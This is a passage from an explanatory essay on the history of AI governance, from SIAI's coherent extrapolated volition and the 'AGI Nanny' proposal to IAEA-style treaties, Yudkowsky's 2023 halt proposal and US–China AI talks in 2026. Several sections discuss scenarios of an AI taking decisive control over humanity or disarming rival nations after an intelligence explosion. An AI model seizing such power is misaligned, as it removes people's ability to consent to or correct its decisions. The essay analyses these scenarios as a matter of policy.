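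Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could turn the machine off but could not steer it. If they disliked the result, they could try another method, but he thought they should get no more than about three attempts. Otherwise they might keep trying until they got a future that suited them.

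Yudkowsky hoped this would remove the motive to fight over the first AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building an AI and fearing a terrible mistake, and he asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same machine. They could not expect him to follow the Quran, so their best advice would be to distrust his current opinions and consult all of humanity, and they should follow it themselves.

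### Hibbard's objection

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought the new proposal was an improvement but complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity. Yudkowsky had described what a machine should do once SIAI built it, and seemed to assume that SIAI would build one first. Hibbard found this hard to imagine because SIAI was competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

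He also predicted that if SIAI succeeded first, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He cited the NSA's short-lived secrecy order against Davida. The order is weak evidence for a takeover, but it does show that an agency might act quickly against a small research project if it recognised a threat to national security.

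Hibbard's best objection was that if SIAI's AI shut down because humanity's extrapolated wishes did not agree, people would be safe from it, but other developers could still build theirs. If SIAI's supporters had stayed out of politics, as he thought Yudkowsky was advising, nobody would have prepared a law to stop those developers.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky later explained that the AI should act only where people's wishes agreed and keep their options open on everything else. This helps if people agree on some things, such as not wanting to die, and disagree on others, but not if an AI with different goals is built first.

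SIAI discouraged some of the argument. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky announced that members of the SL4 mailing list had to donate to SIAI before speculating about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of discussion, and $1,000 allowed unlimited discussion until the singularity. Critics could still point out problems for free. He regarded the speculation as an enjoyable distraction from the technical work, and it probably was. But people who may have to live under a machine's decisions reasonably want to know what those decisions might be.

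### Goertzel's open project and AI guardian

Ben Goertzel wanted to build advanced AI too, but he rejected both SIAI's level of alarm and its preference for closed projects. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had never seen a clear logical argument that building advanced AI without a proof of safety would almost certainly end in disaster. He accepted that there were risks, including human extinction.

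In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) expressed "a strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups", even if their members were saints. They preferred to publish the code of OpenCog, their own AI project, so that many people could find its faults. They admitted that terrorists could copy it, but a secret project might not be safer, since one of its members could defect, its leaders could change their aims, or outsiders could take it by force.

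Goertzel also wanted people, instead of a machine, to work out what humanity's shared values were. Groups with opposing views would explore possible futures together in detail, as South Africans had done while ending apartheid. Each group would have to agree that the result included enough of what it cared about. He called this "coherent blended volition". One clear advantage over Yudkowsky's method is that it asks people for their actual agreement instead of predicting it. However, nobody has shown how to hold such a conversation with billions of people.

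A more drastic option was an "AGI Nanny", an AI of at least human intelligence with broad powers to watch and police the world but no goal of redesigning itself. It would let most science continue but forcibly prevent anyone from building a much more intelligent AI too early. Once people understood such machines and their ethics well enough, it would give up its power.

This guardian would be less ambitious than a Sysop and hold only temporary authority. It could also stop the private group of 2003, which no government was equipped to do. But someone would have to decide when humanity had matured, and the guardian would then have to give up its authority. Goertzel and Pitt asked how it could come to power ethically and did not offer an answer. They also saw that a second team might use the same published code to build a rapidly self-improving AI, and the guardian would then have to get ahead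 of that AI before it could prevent such competition.

### Would being careful have given a group the right to decide?

Suppose SIAI had been right that it had the best researchers, that its design would work, and that waiting would let a careless project win. That might have justified building the machine, but it would not have given SIAI the right to decide how everyone else should live, just as a surgeon who knows exactly which operation a patient needs still has to ask for consent.

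In an emergency, a doctor can treat an unconscious patient without consent. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that humanity needed "emergency first aid". A hard takeoff that lasted a few days might leave no time for a vote. But he expected the programmers to work on the machine's starting goals for years, and during that time humanity, unlike an unconscious patient, could be asked.

Yudkowsky had a stricter rule for people. He wrote that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's true wishes. He exempted superintelligent machines because they could predict Fred's wishes much better, and because obeying a dangerous request might kill people. But Fred would have no independent way to check the prediction. Yudkowsky even thought the machine should probably not show people its reasoning, so that they would develop their own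 philosophies instead of adopting its conclusions.

Yudkowsky's attitude to secrecy makes the problem worse, because people cannot object to a decision hidden from them. In 2001, he wrote that a project in the middle of a hard takeoff should phone SIAI's specialist in Friendly AI, and that the specialist should tell nobody else, "including me". He feared that public panic would interfere at the worst moment, and he may have been right about the panic.

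SIAI did publish its plans when it could have kept them private, and critics such as Hibbard used them to argue against it. Yudkowsky also admitted that programmers who handed decisions to humanity would still be making a decision. A group that took legitimacy seriously could have gone further by letting outsiders inspect its work and giving some of them the power to stop it. The Last Judge was a step in this direction, but only the programmers would have chosen the judge.

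Christine Peterson, who had testified at Sherman's hearing, later wrote a paper with her colleagues Miller and Duettmann about reducing the risk of human extinction without centralised solutions. The paper opens with James Madison's remark that if angels governed people, governments would need no controls. SIAI hoped to build something like an angel, but until someone could show that it had succeeded, Madison's argument for controls would have applied to both the machine and its builders.

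### Who controls Anthropic?

Today's leading developers are companies with investors, and their ownership documents show who can make their decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

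The rest of the board can therefore outvote the directors chosen by shareholders. This partly addresses Hibbard's fear that companies would build the most powerful AIs purely for profit. Investors who want a faster release cannot pick most of the board, and the trustees own no Anthropic shares whose value they might want to protect.

But the arrangement gives a great deal of power to a few trustees whom the public did not choose. Shareholders have no say over most of the board, and other people affected by what Anthropic builds have no vote. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow amendments to it.

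## Could an international body have enforced limits?

Most of the people affected by SIAI's machine would have lived outside the United States and had no part in choosing its builders. An international body could have given their governments a say. It might also have stopped projects outside US jurisdiction. If Congress had banned the private group's work in 2003, the six programmers could have moved abroad with their 20 desktops and continued.

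At Sherman's hearing, Brad Miller, a Democrat from North Carolina, asked whether America's competitors in nanotechnology were pausing over ethics or safety, and raised the possibility of a "race at the bottom". According to the House Committee on Science's transcript, Kurzweil replied that ethical concerns were not slowing anyone down. Peterson mentioned having seen a figure of $300 million for Chinese spending, and said the money would go further there because scientists earned less.

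Winner answered Miller by calling for "trans-national institutions". He wanted them for research and debate, so they would have had no more power than his citizens' panels. Rohrabacher objected even to that, complaining about people proposing "global panels, for Pete's sake".

Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, treated the problem as one of arms control in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He wrote that several writers wanted regulation to slow AI down and allow more time to make it safe. Singularity enthusiasts replied that competition between countries would make regulation fail, and some cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof. Shulman thought AI differed from nuclear weapons in ways that made the comparison less simple.

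### What would the body have had to do?

An international body would have had to define the forbidden activity, find it, inspect it and respond when someone broke the rule. The usual model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United Nations set up in 1957 to promote nuclear power and keep it from military use. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material.

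The IAEA works from a fairly exact definition, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium, for example, as roughly the amount a country needs for a first bomb. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors then weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but if material is missing, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

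Each step has failed at some point. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they checked only what Iraq had declared. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the inspectors have made it much harder for a country to build a bomb in secret, and most countries have never tried.

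### Hibbard's treaty and Hughes's surveillance network

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed "international bodies analogous to the IAEA" to coordinate the regulation and inspection of AI. The treaties behind them would forbid any military use of learning machines above his speed threshold. When he made the proposal, North Korea had been without IAEA inspectors for five months.

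This would have left each country free to build such machines for civilian purposes, much as the nuclear treaty lets countries build power stations. But an inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, whereas a learning machine that plans hospital deliveries could be switched to planning an invasion within hours. In the stricter version of Hibbard's domestic plan, the US government would also have run the only American project, and other governments would have had trouble believing it was purely civilian.

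Hibbard made the task easier in one respect, because he thought enforcement would be necessary only until the singularity, after which safe AIs would take over the problem. He also warned that a fast-growing AI might frighten governments into a "national security war over AI". An inspectorate that they trusted might have helped to prevent such a war.

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, answered Joy in a 2001 essay, *Relinquishment or Regulation*, and again in a book chapter, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He agreed with Joy about the dangers but saw no prospect of a worldwide ban, because the same technologies could cure diseases and provide energy. He welcomed professional codes, national laws and export controls as ways to gain time. But he thought that only international agencies with powers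 to monitor, verify and punish would be enough in the end, with punishments ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

Hughes expected inspections of AI laboratories to be useless. He called the idea of a "facility" for AI research "completely irrelevant", partly because he thought a mind with its own will might emerge unplanned from complex computer networks. He therefore wanted to monitor the networks themselves. He suggested that the companies and public bodies around the world that already cooperated to detect computer viruses should work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for such minds.

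Virus scanners recognise code or behaviour that someone has seen before. Nobody had seen a self-willed machine, so Hughes's watchers would not have known what to look for. A system able to inspect the world's computer traffic would also have been a far larger version of the Total Information Awareness project, which Congress had closed in 2003. Hughes acknowledged the threat to freedom but replied that secret programmes are harder to hide in open societies, where unions, campaigners and journalists can raise the alarm.

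His most practical precedent came from trade. International agreements on copyright and patents oblige governments to stop their own companies from copying other people's work, and countries that fail to do so can face sanctions. A similar treaty on AI would have required the United States to pass and enforce a law or face a penalty, rather than sending foreign inspectors to the private group's office. So the international body would still have depended on a national authority that did not exist.

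### Posner's test for dangerous research

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and influential legal scholar, also considered superhuman machines in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He listed AI, nanotechnology and particle colliders as possible sources of scientific accidents, and wrote that "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response". According to MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, he seemed to have reached this view from Kurzweil's work without knowing of Joy's or Yudkowsky's.

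But Posner did not propose an international regulator for AI. His "international EPA" (environmental protection agency) was for global warming, according to a hostile review from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank. For risky research, he wanted a US federal agency to compare the costs and benefits of each project.

Posner's book analyses four dangers in detail (asteroids, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism), but not AI. According to *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review, Posner divided the amount people spend each year to prevent a disaster by the loss it would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. He put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths at $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for people who would never be born.

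If the world spent $600,000 a year on preventing an AI catastrophe in 2004, Posner's method gives an implied probability of one in a billion. Anyone who thought the true risk was higher would have reason to spend more, but as Parson points out, the calculation does not show whether any available measure would work. Parson also notes that governments can easily control collider research because the machines are so large and expensive. A federal agency could have refused to fund a collider, but the private group of 2003 would never have applied to it for funding.

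### What can an inspector detect?

Joy, Hibbard and Hughes all borrowed from treaties on weapons, but inspectors have a much easier job with some weapons than with others.

| Target | What gives it away | What helps to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Radiation, traces on a cotton swab, large reactors and enrichment plants | Small undeclared plants, or a government that refuses entry |
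| Pathogens | Laboratory tests that identify the organism | Vaccine laboratories may keep the same organisms, and staff can destroy a culture and regrow it from one vial |
| Large computers | Chip purchases, electricity use and waste heat | The building looks much the same whatever program is running |
| Software | Code, activity logs or an employee who talks | Anyone can copy it to another country in minutes |

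Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought AI belonged near the bottom of such a list. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so they expected verification to require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both, throughout every country that signed.

Hibbard had been more hopeful because he expected the first intelligent machine to fill a large building. Inspectors in 2003 could have found a computer like Japan's Earth Simulator, which had a hall of its own. But to learn what it was doing, they would have needed its owners to show them programs and records, which a company might regard as its most valuable secrets and an army might regard as classified. Governments had just refused that kind of inspection for biology.

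### The biological weapons talks of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, Joy's favourite precedent, shows that a country can secretly break a ban that has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the leak until 1992.

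In 1995, member countries began negotiating a system of checks. By the spring of 2001, they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories, and a new organisation would choose some at random for short visits. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an investigation.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose companies' secrets and the country's defences against germ weapons. That December, the US delegation tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The United States rejected only the new checks and remained a member of the convention, although Hughes wrote that it had withdrawn.

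Countries other than the United States were also obstacles. Hughes notes that developing countries insisted on help in acquiring biotechnology for peaceful purposes. He adds that neither the United States nor Russia had accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites in their arms treaties of the early 1990s.

The American objection had some merit. Within months of the July decision, someone mailed anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a vaccine researcher at an army laboratory. The convention permits such work, and inspectors on a short visit to his laboratory would probably have found nothing wrong.

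An AI treaty would have met even stronger resistance of the same kind. The draft on biological weapons covered a limited number of laboratories, and governments already agreed that the weapons were illegal. In 2001 they had no such agreement about superhuman machines, and ordinary computing was worth far more money than biotechnology.

### How a cloning treaty became a declaration

A treaty on human cloning looked more achievable, because almost every government opposed cloning babies. France and Germany asked the UN for a ban in 2001. In December 2002, Brigitte Boisselier, the Raelian scientist whom the FDA had warned, announced that a cloned baby had been born. She never let independent scientists test the claim, but it gave negotiators a good reason to hurry.

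They then spent two more years arguing about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for medical research and destroy them after a few days. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries would not accept a treaty against cloning babies that did not also ban this research, while Britain, Belgium and others would not accept one that did. In November 2003, a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

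In March 2005, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to prohibit all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", a phrase countries could interpret as they liked. Britain said it would continue to allow the research.

Almost all governments agreed that cloning human beings should be banned, but they produced no global treaty because they disagreed about related work. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have faced such disagreement from the start. Joy wanted to stop whole lines of research, Hibbard wanted to ban military uses of fast learning machines, and most AI researchers saw no reason to ban anything. A smaller group of countries might have done better. The Council of Europe had already opened a binding ban on cloning human beings for signature in 1998, but it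 applied only to countries that ratified it.

### Would governments have kept their promises?

Shulman and Armstrong thought countries had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. When another country gets nuclear weapons, its neighbours can still rely on deterrence or on a nuclear-armed ally. But a country that set off an intelligence explosion might disarm everyone else, or destroy everyone by accident.

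The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States but was never helpless. With AI, a gap of a few months might be enough to leave a rival helpless. If machines did research 100 times as fast as people, a rival three months behind would be behind by 25 years of research at human speed.

A treaty limiting AI research would have been harder to enforce than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After North Korea left that treaty, other governments had years to impose sanctions, and it remained a poor country with a few nuclear weapons. A country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might no longer have cared about sanctions, so an AI inspectorate would have had to catch violators before they succeeded.

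An accident would threaten every country, but the benefits of finishing first would go mainly to the winner, so each country has a reason to race. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If its leaders thought only of their own citizens, they would ignore 96 per cent of the deaths in a global disaster, while their country would get most of the advantage of winning. Shulman and Armstrong found little historical evidence of how leaders would behave. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations made it look extremely unlikely, so nobody had to give up the bomb to avoid it.

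SIAI doubted that governments would refrain from developing advanced AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that AI might end diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war. They expected these benefits, and the advantage AI would give over competitors, to make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce".

This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a treaty that shares the benefits. The nuclear treaty offered countries help with nuclear power in return for inspections, and most of them accepted. Shulman and Armstrong suggested something similar for AI. The powers would develop it more slowly, under stricter safety rules, and all of them would profit. They also thought that early AI systems might give some countries a decisive lead without causing a catastrophe, and that those countries could then use the systems to impose safety rules on everyone else.

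### What changed Yudkowsky's mind?

In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an essay in *Time* that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold and make no exceptions for their own armies. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

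He had thought for 20 years that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, but he had come to doubt that anyone could design a good one in time. In 2001, he had expected people clever enough to build an AI to be clever enough to make it safe. But at the end of 2020, his institute, by then called MIRI, announced that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, the companies making progress had trained their systems on huge amounts of data and could not explain in detail how those systems worked. This was close to the brute-force route he had feared. In *Time*, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more, and that nobody was on course to do it.

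The political prospects had also improved. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the subject familiar to the public, and by the following spring leading researchers were signing warnings about extinction. In January 2024, MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international agreement to halt progress.

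The new plan avoids some of his old objections to Joy. He had thought Joy's ban would fail unless everyone joined, but an agreement backed by force needs only the most powerful countries to join. He had also argued that cheaper computers would let ever smaller groups build an AI, so he now proposed to lower the limit on training as methods improved.

That limit could become very low. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips run at about eight times Hibbard's 2003 threshold. Yudkowsky, Hibbard's old opponent, was now suggesting a rule quite like Hibbard's, but without the requirement about happiness.

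In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict some research. He admits that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors could count chips, but they would find it much harder to check whether researchers were obeying the restrictions.

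An air strike on a data centre could rest on intelligence as bad as that behind the United States' 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was fought over weapons that did not exist. The threat of force would also be credible only against weak countries. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and both have nuclear weapons, so a halt would depend on whether they wanted it.

The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank that favours free markets, argued that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. It noted that some analysts were more worried about the United States falling behind China than about losing control of AI.

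### What did the United States and China agree in 2026?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

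Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the most specific version, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, the White House had published Joe Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if Bessent's version were in writing, it would apply to armed forces and not limit what a company could build.

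The UN has moved slowly on a narrower subject. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had wanted to spend five years on a nonbinding agreement.

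### Can any international body compel a developer?

The General Assembly also created a UN scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel can only publish assessments. The Security Council can give governments binding orders. In 2004 it ordered every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle order them to restrict AI, but either the United States or China could veto that. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

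The European Commission comes closest to having the power to enforce limits on companies, because the EU's 27 members have given it authority over their shared market. But it would have little power over a company that trained a superhuman machine in Texas or Shenzhen and kept it out of Europe.

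## Why did no institution take the role?

No institution tried to regulate advanced AI research in the early 2000s. Congress could have passed a licensing law, and DARPA could have written safety conditions into its contracts for the "cognitive" system it had started to fund. Their unwillingness to act therefore needs explaining at least as much as any inability. The two can overlap, since officials seldom propose a rule they expect to be unworkable.

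There are five common explanations. Most experts thought human-level AI was far off or impossible. Nobody could define which research a rule would cover. No accident had happened, and there was no organised public demand for rules. Governments wanted the economic and military benefits. Many of the people most worried about AI distrusted government. Only the problem of definition concerns whether an institution could have taken the role.

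### What did experts expect?

In 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark 50 years since the summer workshop that founded the field. The workshop's proposal had conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). In a poll of the anniversary audience on when computers would do so, 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never", according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, which leaves 18 per cent for anything sooner.

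This is weak evidence because AI Impacts could not establish how many people answered, many of them were probably students, and some may have thought that "every aspect" of intelligence included consciousness. But the result fits the mood of the time. That year Bradbury asked in a British newspaper, in *It's a no-brainer*, why the field had still produced nothing worthy of its name.

A smaller survey in 2009 had different results. Ben Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 people at a conference on general intelligence. Fifteen expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, by the 2040s, according to Elhefnawy (2010). Eleven expected superhuman AI by then, but nine said it would never come. Seven expected AI to do research worthy of a Nobel prize within 20 years, according to Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* The nine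 who said "never" are more surprising than the eleven, because people who attend such a conference are more likely than other researchers to believe in its subject.

An official who asked for advice in 2003 would probably have heard that there was nothing to regulate. The environmental group Greenpeace commissioned a review from Imperial College London. The review, *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall, 2003), concluded that "we will not see full AI in our lives", because it needed a long series of conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

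Governments sometimes prepare for remote dangers. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, but in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby ones within ten years. Astronomers could calculate that risk and agreed on what to look for, whereas AI researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI posed a danger at all.

### Why did nanotechnology get a statute?

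Nanotechnology was also speculative in 2003. Its most ambitious aim was a machine that could build almost anything from atoms, and Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, wrote in his foreword to Arnall's review that this was a long way off. Congress still passed a nanotechnology Act that year, which included a clause on superhuman AI. So remoteness alone cannot explain why AI had no law of its own.

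Money explains more. "Nanotechnology" also covered new materials that companies could sell within a few years, and governments spent over $2 billion on it in 2002. Parr called the word a convenient label for getting money out of government budgets. Congress wanted a bill to organise the spending, and Brad Sherman could propose amendments to it.

AI also had profitable uses. About 100 US patents mentioned it in 1989 and about 1,700 in 1999. But governments funded AI through general computer science budgets, and Arnall found no overview of what they spent on it. Sherman had no AI bill to amend, and the one Congress passed at the start of 2021, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, mostly coordinated research.

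The nanotechnology Act led to two university centres on the technology's social effects, according to *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019). The Act did not limit anyone's experiments. It was much easier to pass a statute that funded a speculative technology than to create a regulator for one.

### Could anyone have defined the work?

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found no definition of AI that a regulator could use. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had said that nobody could define intelligence without referring to humans. He also complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. Chess was considered a test of intelligence until computers became good at it.

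Many researchers define AI as a machine that pursues goals. Scherer pointed out that, read loosely, this includes a stamping machine, because its goal is to stamp. A definition based on rational action would cover harmless chess programs and might miss a dangerous program that behaved irrationally. He settled for machines that do tasks that would require intelligence in a human, and admitted that this was circular.

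Cloning was much easier to define than advanced AI research. In November 2001 a British judge ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Within three weeks, Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The law defines the offence in one sentence that any fertility doctor would understand.

But legislators often work with imperfect definitions. Scherer accepted that any legal definition of AI would cover too much or too little, and noted that courts deal with this problem all the time. Bill Hibbard had used a computer's speed, which an inspector can measure, instead of the word "intelligence" in his draft regulation. The lack of a definition was a much more serious obstacle to a ban, which might send an innocent programmer to prison, than to a rule making the owners of very large computers report what they were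 doing.

### Discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque

Even with a good definition, a regulator has to find the work. Scherer argued that the main hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear plants and toxic chemicals, needed expensive, staffed sites, so regulators knew who was responsible and where to find them. He gave four reasons why AI development might be harder to find and inspect.

| Feature | Meaning | A small project in 2003 | Leading work now |
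|---|---|---|---|
| Discreet | It needs little visible equipment | Yes, a few desktops in an office | No, training needs a huge data centre |
| Diffuse | Contributors can work far apart | Yes, by email | Partly, since companies employ their own teams but outsiders modify published models |
| Discrete | People make the parts separately, without coordinating | Yes, with ordinary chips and borrowed software | Yes, but only a few companies make the best chips |
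| Opaque | Outsiders cannot see how the system works | Yes, if the code is secret | Yes, and its developers often cannot explain it either |

Scherer gave scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, as an example of diffuse work. By April 2015, people had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine users made 19 changes, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Some contributors were anonymous, and none could know who would later build the library into a product. Scherer also thought that a company facing strict rules could move its programmers abroad.

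He did not think this made regulation hopeless. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and other large companies were investing heavily. If computing power turned out to be crucial, he wrote, only governments and large corporations might be able to build the strongest systems for many years. He cited an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. A typical 2012 laptop performed 5 × 10¹⁰, so matching the brain would take 20 million laptops.

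Computing power did turn out to be crucial, and the leading projects are now easy to notice. A company can still move its programmers abroad, but building another data centre there would take years. This is the biggest change since 2003, and it weakens the claim that no one can regulate AI because it is too easy to hide.

Once a developer publishes a trained model, however, regulators face the old difficulties again. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, in November 2019. Brundage, who helped decide how to publish it, reports that a public website was running it within an hour. After that, a regulator who wanted to restrict the model would have had to find every copy.

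An inspector could find an AI lab much more easily now than in 2003, but the systems inside are probably harder to understand. In 2003, an inspector with access to Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, could have read its rules one by one. Modern systems learn patterns from data, and *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) notes that their results are harder to interpret than those of other statistical tools.

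### No accident and no campaign

Accidents make regulation more likely, but governments and scientists have also acted without one. In May 2010, automated trading programs helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes, and regulators approved new automatic halts to trading about five weeks later. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also followed incidents involving their models. In 2003 no AI had done anything comparable. But Britain banned human cloning although nobody had cloned a human being, and American biologists accepted limits on their recombinant DNA experiments although recombinant DNA had caused no epidemic.

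The public had some interest in AI. Greenpeace (2002) and the magazine *New Scientist* held a debate that covered AI and robotics, and asked the speakers whether people would notice that they had handed control of their lives to their creations. But no campaign for limits on AI followed. Greenpeace's review covered both AI and nanotechnology. Greenpeace called for a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was evidence that they were safe, but it made no such demand about AI.

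Nanoparticles were already in products, and people could breathe them in. Campaigners could only compare superhuman AI to films, but they could compare carbon nanotubes to asbestos, which had killed people.

Public demand might not have achieved much anyway. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, wanted to stop the manufacture of nanomaterials until scientists understood how they affect living things. It also called for a legally binding international convention to evaluate new technologies, which could have included AI (ETC Group, 2003), but it got neither the halt nor the convention.

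### Did governments want the benefits too much?

Military planners had good reason to value AI. During the 1990–91 Gulf War, the US armed forces used the AI system DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies. According to Arnall, a former director of DARPA reportedly said that DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. Competition between countries also discouraged limits. In the early 1990s Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, argued that forbidding human-level AI "merely assures that someone else will get them first" (quoted in Scherer).

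But these benefits came from specialised programs. Arnall found that no industry had yet identified a strong motive for developing general AI, and few officials were counting on it. Governments also regulate technologies they value, including medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. The US government restricted exports of fast computers, despite the cost to American companies. The desire for economic and military gains explains why nobody wanted to burden ordinary computing. It is a better explanation for governments' reluctance to regulate general AI in the 2020s, when large companies and armies back the technology, than in the early 2000s.

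### The worried people who distrusted government

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that James Hughes and Nick Bostrom founded in 2004, has published a commentary on Scherer's article titled *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?* The commentary attributes the lack of debate partly to a "decidedly anti-government libertarian bent" among some leading thinkers and developers of AI. Good evidence from the early 2000s supports this. Max More thought Joy's proposed ban would lead to tyranny, Kurzweil warned Congress against excessive regulation, and SIAI chose to support its own project instead of lobbying. Legislators therefore heard few requests for rules from the people who took superhuman AI most seriously.

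On the other hand, Joy, Hibbard and Hughes all wanted governments to act. Joy was far more famous than anyone at SIAI, and he failed to persuade governments. A few dozen more supporters probably would not have changed that. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide halt since 2023, with much more public attention than he had in 2003, and governments still have not agreed to one.

### Comparing AI with other technologies

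The explanations are easier to judge across several cases, including some in which institutions did act.

| Technology | Did experts think it was near? | Could an official recognise it? | Had it caused a disaster? | Did anyone organise for limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Yes, it had begun | Yes | No | Yes, the scientists | Conditions on federal grants |
| Human cloning, 2001 | Yes, after Dolly the sheep | Yes | No | Yes | Criminal bans in Britain and elsewhere |
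| Nanotechnology, 2003 | Materials yes, self-copying machines no | Only some of it | No | Yes | Research money and studies |
| Advanced AI, 2003 | Mostly no | No | No | No | One clause and one study topic in the nanotechnology Act |

None of the four cases had involved a disaster, so the absence of one cannot explain why AI was different. Binding rules appeared where experts thought the work would soon be possible and an official could recognise it. Nanotechnology had active campaigners, but the 2003 Act set no binding limits on it. Four hand-picked cases cannot settle the question, but they support the explanations that advanced AI seemed remote and lacked a definition more than they support the others.

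The biologists at Asilomar worked out precise categories of experiment because they were about to do the experiments themselves. But AI researchers who expected no general intelligence in their lifetimes had no reason to spend a week deciding which steps towards it were dangerous.

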